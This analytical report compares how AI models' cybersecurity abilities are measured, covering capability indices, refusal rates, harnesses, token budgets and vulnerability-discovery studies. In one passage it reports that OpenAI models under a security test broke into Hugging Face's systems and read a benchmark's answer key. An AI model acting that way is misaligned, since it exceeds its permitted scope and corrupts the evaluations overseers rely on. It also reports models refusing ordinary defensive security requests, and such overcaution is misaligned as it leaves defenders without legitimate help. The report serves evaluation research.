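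Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a common factor more directly, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. If every test measured something different, no single sum would account for much of the variation.

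The data covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Most models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch AI estimated the missing ones from the five most similar models. This standard technique probably makes the data look somewhat tidier than a complete set of scores would.

The first component accounted for about half the variation. It is in effect an average over all the benchmarks, because its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI calls this component general capability and notes that earlier analyses found the same thing with fewer benchmarks.

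The second component was much smaller. To check whether it meant anything, Epoch AI ran the same analysis on a table of random numbers of the same shape, and found that the second component was only barely larger than chance would produce. It had positive weights on tests in which a model works as an agent, such as operating a desktop computer or doing office tasks in a simulated company, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness".

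One number captures half the variation, which is a lot, but a choice between two models of similar general capability depends on the other half. Some of that half is noise. The second component suggests that some of it also comes from what each developer chose to work on, since Anthropic was known at the time for focusing on coding agents.

The post describes two worlds that would produce the same dominant first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that rise together only because developers pay to improve all of them at once. The author leans slightly towards the contingent view because of Claudiness. The author regards developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as better evidence for that view, though developers might spend the money even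 if such training also improved other skills.

Kimi K3's results fit better with the explanation that skill in programming and skill in exploit development each depend on separate investment. If one general ability governed both, a model that matches Fable 5 on DeepSWE, as Kimi K3 does, should not trail it by 2.0 in log-odds on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2's results fit either explanation, because a lead in general ability and parallel investment in both fields would each produce equal gaps on PortBench and ExploitBench.

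The component analysis can't show whether security is a separate ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which documents the later single-subject indices, notes that the benchmarks behind the general index include almost no security tests. A security component therefore could not have shown up in the analysis. The models in the analysis were also much older than the ones compared here. GPT-5 was among the newest models at either end of the Claudiness scale.

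### Epoch AI's general and cyber indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts general capability on a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which is close to item response theory but works with a model's total score on each benchmark instead of its result on each task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents this as a way of comparing models that have never taken the same test. The formula is:

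predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and its own slope. A steep slope means that scores rise quickly with capability, so the benchmark separates models well for a while and then soon saturates. A shallow slope means that the test has a wide mix of easy and hard questions. A plain log-odds comparison understates the differences between models on such a test. The index can correct for this, at least approximately, but CAISI's one-parameter formula cannot when it is applied to total scores.

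The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 held the record in November 2026 with 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

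Equal steps on such a scale may not represent equal amounts of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that the assumptions of the statistical model determine the size of each step. The same objection applies to log-odds, because treating a gap of 1.7 on PortBench as about equal to one of 1.6 on ExploitBench assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape for both tests. The contrast between gaps of 0.1 and 2.0 for Kimi K3 is much safer, because no sensible curve would turn two nearly equal DeepSWE scores into a large difference.

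Perfect scores, such as GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, cause a more practical difficulty. A score of 100% has infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to substitute something slightly lower. Choosing 99.9% instead of 99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as the whole difference between the two models in the earlier example. In November 2026, *Updating the Epoch Capabilities Index methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a fitting method that gives better-founded margins of error. Two weeks later, Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on how Epoch AI trims scores of 100%.

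To build an index for a single subject, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that subject alone. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall. The general index had few security tests, so for the cyber index Epoch AI first added 34 security benchmarks and fitted them together with the general ones, then estimated each model's security capability.

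This procedure puts all the subject indices on the general scale, which makes them all rise at the same overall rate. Epoch AI warns against using them to judge whether security ability is growing faster than general ability. The indices can still show a sudden jump, or a family of models that does better in one subject than in others. The margins of error can be wide, since a model needs only two tests in a subject to get a score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also advise caution about scores based on few tests.

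For the leading models, security and general capability mostly rise together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart scored both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at 169 on the general index and 171 on the cyber index. The two-point difference is too small to suggest that either model specialises in security.

### Whether open-weight models are further behind in security

In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

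The lag is longer on the cyber index. Lee and Barry (2026) found in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October. It scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

The two figures cover different periods and different models, so the extra two or three months in the security figure may not mean that open-weight models are further behind in security than in general. The general figure is an average over the first months of the year, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The security figure is a snapshot from October, and by then closed models had also improved a great deal on the general index, from about 158 for GPT-5.5 in May to 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The general lag may well have grown as much as the security lag.

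The lag also depends on the date from which it is measured. Six to seven months before October is March and April, when GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so it was only about four to five months behind at release. That is in line with the four to seven months AISI measured between releases for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A lag measured on a given day grows every month until the next open-weight release, regardless of any change in the models' abilities.

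CAISI found the opposite order for GLM-5.2, which lagged by about six months overall and four in security. CAISI fitted the two scales separately and used different tests from Epoch AI's, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, they give little support to the idea that open-weight models as a group are especially weak in security.

The margins of error also make it hard to establish a difference of two months between two lags. In May, Epoch AI gave GPT-5.5 a general score of 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8, and Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The ranges overlap even though the scores are 6.6 points apart. This overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, since part of the uncertainty concerns the scale as a whole and shifts both scores together.

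A cyber index is also too broad to measure exploit development on its own. It combines dozens of security tests into one number, so a model such as Kimi K3 could get a middling score that doesn't match its result on either CyberGym or ExploitBench.

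## How refusals and test set-up change a security score

Item response theory treats every failure as a lack of ability. But a model can also fail a security task because it refused, a filter blocked it or it ran out of tokens, and it can succeed because its training data contained the answer. A security score therefore reflects the model's tendency to refuse and the test conditions as well as its ability.

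### Counting refusals

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, gave models three attempts at each of the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in the Cybench benchmark. They ran the models through the developers' commercial services, including their safeguards, and counted every refusal as a failure. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Success rate | Attempts refused, out of 117 | Success rate on the other attempts |
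|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 | – |

Luna and Terra are smaller relatives of Sol, yet Sol has the lowest raw success rate of the three. Leaving out refusals reverses the order, but that isn't a fair measure of ability either, because Sol's 100% comes from only 11 attempts and the challenges that get past a filter may be easier. Fable 5's score of zero doesn't measure its ability, and on a defensive exercise where models use log files to investigate a recorded attack, it scored 88.4% to Sol's 91.4%.

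Leaving refusals out can also inflate a model's score. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well agents deal with a break-in that has already happened. Claude Opus 4.7 refused every attempt at one of the ten scenarios, and its published average covers only the other nine. On one of the benchmark's two measures, that average is 79.0, just ahead of the older Opus 4.6 at 78.2. Scoring the refused scenario as zero would give Opus 4.7 about 71, below both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that scored 76.3. The published average measures the quality of only the work Opus 4.7 agrees to do, so a user with all ten problems would get a result closer to 71.

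A model can refuse so many tasks that it gets no score. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security tasks SaferAI set.

### Filters and trained refusals

A refusal can come from a filter outside the model or from the model itself, which learned in post-training to decline certain requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) recorded the two separately. The study asked ten models to do three jobs on each of 430 pieces of flawed software: explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. Security experts rated how much more work it would take to turn each proof of concept into a usable attack. The study counted requests for explanations and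 for the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and all other requests as risky.

Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. Filters outside the models, including automatic switches to a weaker model, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and GLM-5.3 accepted all 1,290 requests.

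The refusals did not closely match how dangerous the requests were. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less dangerous proofs of concept and 76% of the more dangerous ones. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted only 38% of safe requests but succeeded on 78% of those it accepted, compared with 60% for Opus 4.8. Explaining a legitimate purpose did not reliably help defenders. It made little difference to three of the five models tested this way, and Opus 5.5 accepted fewer safe requests with an explanation than without one.

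The 99.5% figure doesn't show that the models would have helped with the filters off, because when a filter acts first, the model has no chance to refuse.

### More willing or more able

OpenAI has published figures that separate the two layers for one model. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that has extra training for security work and is available only to approved defenders. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login.

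| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, system-level safeguards off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI designed this test to measure refusals, so the jump from 1.5% to 95.0% reflects how often the models refuse and doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Cyber is 63 times better at writing exploits. Turning off the outside filters adds only half a percentage point, so Sol's own training is enough to make it refuse nearly all of these requests.

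Yet Sol scores well over 70% on ExploitBench with its system-level safeguards off. A model's trained refusals evidently depend heavily on the request. CAISI found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which refused most plainly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in CAISI's safeguard test. A low completion rate on one set of requests therefore can't be used to correct a score on another.

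The evidence that GPT-5.6-Cyber is also more able is mixed. It beats Sol on ExploitGym and on a private OpenAI test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. If Sol refused some of the ExploitGym tasks, part of that lead also comes from willingness. Sol does better on a test that includes writing up the flaws, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also leads on ExploitBench with the usual 300 turns, though the gap narrows at 600. So the extra training made the model far more willing, and more able at some of the tasks it targeted, but not better at every kind of security work.

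The difference between willingness and ability also matters when comparing GPT-6 Cyber with the general model GPT-6 Astra. A higher completion rate would show only that GPT-6 Cyber is more willing. ExploitBench could not show that it is more able, because GPT-6 Astra already scores 100%. ExploitGym could, because GPT-6 Astra succeeds on only 42% of its tasks, but the testers would have to count each model's refusals separately. The GPT-5.6 results give some reason to expect gains on particular tasks, but they come from a different pair of models and can't show whether GPT-6 Cyber is more able than GPT-6 Astra.

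### Scores with safeguards off

CAISI turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but left their trained refusals in place. Turning off the safeguards also makes the comparison with open-weight models fairer, since a developer cannot impose an outside filter on a model that people run on their own computers.

The resulting scores are closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what an ordinary customer will get. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Approved defenders can get around this through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which offers Sol without its system-level safeguards in one tier and GPT-5.6-Cyber in the other. Customers outside such a programme need results from the version of the model they can buy.

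In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models taking a security test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

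Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 is far behind the Claude models on ExploitBench, but reading logs doesn't require the ability to write browser exploits, and a weaker model that does the task is more useful than a stronger one that refuses it. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

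### Harness and precision

Refusals aside, the software around a model can affect its score more than a new version of the model. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports 84.0% for the same model in Tencent's own system. Replacing GLM-5.1 with GLM-5.2 in that system added only 0.8 points.

GLM-5.2 scores 77.2% on CyberGym in Z.ai's comparison and 84.8% in Tencent's system, which is a point higher than Mythos 5 scores in Z.ai's comparison. A difference of a few points therefore doesn't show which model is better unless both were tested in the same harness. A harness can also give the agent information that CyberGym's rules don't allow. Tencent (2026) had to correct an earlier protocol that gave the agent feedback from the repaired version of the program.

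Specialised tools also help in other kinds of security work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the security company Semgrep, in which AI systems looked for website flaws that expose one user's data to another. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%, while Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%.

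GLM-5.2's recorded scores on ExploitBench are much closer together, at 21.4 from CAISI and 24.4 from Z.ai. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and tuned the harness to match the public version. The three-point difference is about 20 of the 656 flags, which could be chance if the true margin of error is wider than the one CAISI reports. The later joint assessment by the British and American institutes also produced a score of 24, so the difference is unlikely to come from Z.ai inflating its own model's score.

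Another possible cause is quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters at lower precision so that it needs less memory and runs faster. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with 8-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones because Z.ai appears to do the same for its customers. To check that this did no serious damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. Those tests consist of separate questions, so they can't rule out small errors that build up over a 300-turn exploit.

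### Token budgets

A model that works as an agent can use a larger budget to try more ideas and recover from more mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found, in work with Irregular, that the success rate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here a and b are constants for a given model and set of tasks, and each doubling of the budget adds b. For example, AISI describes a model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so b is 5.4 percentage points. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%, but about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

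The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an even larger effect in a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group. Lyptus measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Raising the token budget from 2 million to 10 million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the gain from the larger budget equals about ten months of progress, which is more than the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models.

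The token budget would matter a lot if one model had more tokens than the other, but much of its effect cancels out when both have the same budget. AISI found that newer models make better use of extra tokens than older ones, so a tight limit tends to hide part of the leaders' advantage. But open models' lag behind closed ones may not change much with a higher limit. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

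AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort at elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability). In a separate analysis, AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple harness lower every model's success rate, but it keeps them so that results stay comparable.

A larger budget helps more on some tasks than on others. Kassianik and colleagues found that increasing the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge raised the Cybench score of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, from 76% to 86%. Doubling the limit again on the log investigation raised the model's score by less than one point.

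### Published solutions

Contamination means that the answers to a test were in the model's training data. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains why this is hard to avoid with known flaws, whose causes, patches and exploits may already be public. The model may still have to build the software and adapt an attack to it, so a success can combine real skill with recall. Saebo and colleagues plant a new random string for nearly every test that uses one, so the model can't recall the string, though it could still recall the method.

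Kassianik and colleagues tested whether models could answer from memory by asking the questions from their log investigation without giving the models any tools. Some models still answered a substantial share, so the scores near 90% on that exercise probably overstate how well the models investigate.

A model can also access the answers during a test. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and read the answer key to ExploitGym. OpenAI now runs the benchmark in its own isolated environment and monitors the models for misbehaviour.

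Irregular instead tests models on real systems, with no planted flaws and no suggested route. These tests also become outdated, because newly found flaws eventually become public. Irregular therefore compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time.

### How much of the gap these factors could produce

Mythos 5 ran ExploitBench with its safeguards off, so outside filters did not cause the gap between its score of 78 and Kimi K3's score of 32.

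Refusals could have lowered Kimi K3's score, and counting them would show whether they did. Results from similar models make a large effect unlikely. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse ExploitBench tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it attempted FrontierCyber tasks, inspecting code and building its own tools, but solved none.

Differences in scoring and set-up could explain a noticeable part of the 46-point gap. Counting the best of three attempts instead of the average raises Mythos 5's score by 11 points, and GLM-5.2's scores vary by three points between testers. Subtracting both leaves more than 30 points. A harness built for Kimi K3 might raise its score, as Tencent's harness raised GLM-5.1's by 15 points on CyberGym, but it would have to add more than twice as much to close the remaining gap.

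Extra time wouldn't close the gap between Kimi K3 and Mythos 5 either. On ExploitGym, Kimi K3 went from 36 successes in two hours to 70 in six. If each further tripling of the time added another 34, Kimi K3 would need about nine days to reach the 181 that Mythos 5 manages in two hours.

Contamination is the hardest factor to rule out, since Mythos 5's training data may have included more accounts of the V8 flaws than Kimi K3's. But Kimi K3's developer had at least as much time to collect them, because the model came out a month after Fable 5. Mythos 5 is also far ahead on ExploitGym, where most of the flaws are in other software, so any advantage it got from its training data probably goes beyond remembered V8 exploits.

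## Security work as several separate skills

Kimi K3 is far behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but not at every security task. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) describes a search of four codebases for website flaws that expose one user's data to another. Kimi K3 found 22% to 24% of the known flaws, depending on which company hosted it, while Anthropic's Mythos found 14%. About 76% of Kimi K3's reports were correct, compared with 80% of Mythos's.

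This comparison is imperfect because Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its findings by a different method. The harness also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both ran with just a standard prompt. GLM-5.3's exploitation scores are more than double GLM-5.2's, but it found only 11.7% of the website flaws, while GLM-5.2 found 16.0%. The difference is about six flaws and could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the training that made GLM-5.3 better at exploits helped it find website flaws.

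### The stages of a code audit

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that security work is a series of very different tasks, and that a model's size or price doesn't predict how well it does all of them. Fort founded AISLE, whose AI system finds and patches flaws, and so has a commercial interest in the claim that the surrounding system matters more than the model. But dividing the work into stages is fairly standard.

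| Stage | What the model has to do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Pick the functions worth examining, out of thousands | An overview of the codebase and of where outside data enters it |
| Detecting a flaw | Notice what is wrong in a piece of code | Familiarity with common mistakes and, for subtle flaws, exact reasoning |
| Rejecting false alarms | Recognise that suspicious-looking code is safe | Careful tracing of data through the program |
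| Judging severity | Work out who could reach the flaw and what harm they could do | Knowledge of how people deploy the software |
| Building an exploit | Turn the flaw into control of the program | A stock of techniques, and engineering over many steps |
| Patching | Remove the cause without breaking anything | An understanding of what the code is meant to do |

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, add patch checking as a separate task, because a wrong fix can pass all of a program's tests. For exploit building, Lee and Brumley observed that models drew on general techniques from their training data, much as a human specialist would. They also found 429 attempts that reused a fixed memory address from a published exploit write-up. None earned credit, because the address changes between runs.

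Shi and colleagues tested two skills on the same 615 flaws. In the patching test, the model received an input that triggers the flaw and the crash log. In the other test, it had to find a flaw and trigger a crash from scratch, with a budget of $10 and 90 minutes.

| Model | Patched a given flaw | Triggered a crash from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 29.6% |
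| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.2-Codex is the worst of the four at patching and narrowly the best at triggering crashes. The harnesses may explain some of this, since each model ran in its own developer's harness. Sonnet 4.5 triggered half as many crashes when Shi and colleagues moved it to a different harness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) found that the agent, the framework around it and the dataset can all materially change how good a model's patches appear.

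Judgement is another skill that doesn't always improve with the others. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports on tests by XBOW, a company whose AI agents probe live websites for weaknesses. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer website flaws than Opus 4.6, the newest model available for comparison. But when XBOW asked the models whether a given script was safe to run against a customer's site, Mythos Preview was right 77.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 81.2%. Mythos Preview tended to apply rules literally where Opus 4.6 followed their intent. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings.

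### AISLE's test of the Mythos flaws

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and showcased flaws it had found. The best known, a 17-year-old flaw in the open-source operating system FreeBSD, could give an outsider complete control of a machine. Fort wanted to know how much of this analysis small, cheap models could reproduce.

For the FreeBSD test, Fort gave eight models only the function that contains the flaw, rather than the surrounding code. Fort also told them that the function handles data from the network and that one of the lengths it uses comes from the incoming message. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight found the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

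A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system, was much harder. Spotting it requires reasoning about what happens when a very large number wraps around to a small one, and the prompt hinted at this. Only one of the eight models, OpenAI's small open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, explained the flaw fully.

Fort also used a short program that looks open to attack but in fact throws the attacker's input away. Many large commercial models wrongly called it vulnerable, while some much smaller ones got it right. (Fort first ran this test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it.)

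After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the repaired function. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the old and repaired code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. The most common argument was that the length could be negative, but the code's number type doesn't allow negative values.

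| Model | FreeBSD flaw | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe | OpenBSD flaw (Fort's grade) | Harmless program judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | found | 3 of 3 | A+ | no |
| GPT-OSS-20b | found | 0 of 3 | C | yes |
| Kimi K2 | found | 0 of 3 | A− | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | found | 0 of 3 | B− | yes |
| Qwen3 32B | found | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| Codestral 2508 | found | 1 of 3 | D | no |

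No model does well in every column. But each column tests only one piece of code, so the table can't show which model is generally best at, say, rejecting false alarms. Every model found the obvious flaw, so finding one is little help in predicting a model's other abilities.

The experiment barely tests exploit development. Fort asked the models how they would fit an attack into the limited space the FreeBSD flaw allows. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution of delivering it in 15 pieces. Several suggested other approaches, but nobody ran them, so it is unknown whether any would have worked. Fort acknowledges that Mythos Preview's real advantage may be in exploit development.

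### Searching a whole codebase

Critics objected that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by giving them the right function. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested this objection by running five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight times each on the whole file and eight times each on the function alone.

On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 explained the mechanism in all eight runs when it was given only the function, but in two when it was given the whole file. Opus 4.6 went from eight to zero, although in seven of its whole-file runs it reached the right function after first reporting something else. On the OpenBSD flaw, only one of the 40 whole-file runs put the right function first, and even that explanation was incomplete. So the objection is sound, at least for models working from a simple prompt, and a single file is still far less to search than an operating system.

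However, a better system can do some of the narrowing. When Vidoc Security used a workflow that splits code into chunks, both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD finding, but only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one.

AISLE responded by building a scanner that doesn't need a person to point it to the right function. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a deliberately simple program that goes through each file in a codebase separately. A cheap model writes a briefing on the file, uses it to look for flaws, and then re-examines each finding over several rounds. The model can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it can't run anything.

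Fort first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw, running each of six models three times. The models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the repaired file. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 12 false alarms out of 18, because the two tests used partly different models and the scanner test counted only false reports of this flaw, not other mistaken alarms about the file.

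Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, on FreeBSD's entire kernel (about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines). After ten hours, hundreds of findings had passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants, and several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the same part of the system as the Mythos flaw. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, went to the security team, which had not yet judged its severity when Fort published. All the scans and tests cost less than $100.

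This answers much of the objection. A cheap model can find real, previously unreported bugs in a large codebase if a program runs it over all the code. But Fort expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex logical flaws that AISLE has found by other means, and doesn't claim that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. People and stronger tools also had to sort the real findings from the rest.

### False alarms when flaws are rare

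Most code is sound, so even a detector that never misses a flaw can produce a useless list of alerts. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags two thirds of the sound functions. In 1,000 functions, it raises 667 alerts, of which 666 are false.

In general, if r is the share of functions with a flaw, d the share of flaws the model detects, and f the share of sound functions it wrongly flags, then:

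share of alerts that are real = (r × d) / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Reducing f from two thirds to 1% raises the share of alerts that are real sixtyfold, to about one in 11. Missing half the flaws only halves that share. When flaws are this rare, a model's ability to recognise safe code matters far more to the person reading the alerts than a few extra percentage points of detection.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and a false alarm rate of two thirds is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. That rate matches Fort's 12 false alarms out of 18, but those all came from one function that closely resembles a flawed one, and the prompt encouraged the models to find something.

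In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. The scanner produced 157 candidate defects, and 30 passed its checks. Only one of the 30 was real, and it wasn't the Mythos flaw. Gemma caught that flaw in all 17 later scans of the file containing it, so the first miss was bad luck.

The false alarms were more persistent, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model checks whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw. This cut the list from 30 findings to 5. In five trials, clearbluejar gave the new stage the Mythos flaw, and the stage kept it every time.

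Demonstrating the flaw is an even stricter test. If a model can crash the program or exploit the flaw, the flaw is real, so skill in exploit development helps defenders reject false alarms. But Semgrep points out that a team that acts only on demonstrated flaws will ignore the real ones its model couldn't exploit.

### Where Mythos Preview was ahead

Anthropic's own tests showed that a model can find flaws without being able to exploit them reliably. Opus 4.6 had found a number of flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but Anthropic reports that it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, that model produced working exploits 181 times.

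Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed all the public evidence and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploit development, it combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

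The interval is wide, but it excludes zero. According to Epoch AI, some people had seen no difference between the two models because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

No unsaturated benchmark was available for discovery, so Epoch AI used public records. Among 21 major organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In June the count reached about 1,550, more than three times the highest monthly count before the Mythos announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026).

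But spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners' search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The data-transfer program curl is a useful test case because other AI tools had already scanned it thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl is only one project, though, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find.

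Later evidence mostly supports Epoch AI's caution about discovery. Lbath and colleagues reviewed thousands of sources and found that AI agents could already discover, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help by October 2025, six months before Mythos Preview. Public records for 2026 also don't show how much of the surge is due to any one model, since fewer than 3% of them name an AI system as the finder.

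Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery lies in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 Mythos findings they assessed. That rate is high, but it covers only findings that reached an assessor. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that nobody can tell whether the published examples are typical without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output.

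### How chains magnify small differences

Building an exploit takes many steps, and one failure can ruin the whole attempt. If a task has n independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability p, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Over 16 steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 19% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable succeeds 72% of the time. The two models would differ by 8 percentage points on a test of single steps, but the second would complete almost four times as many 16-step tasks.

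Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s:

number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, the 90% model can manage about 7 steps and the 98% model about 34.

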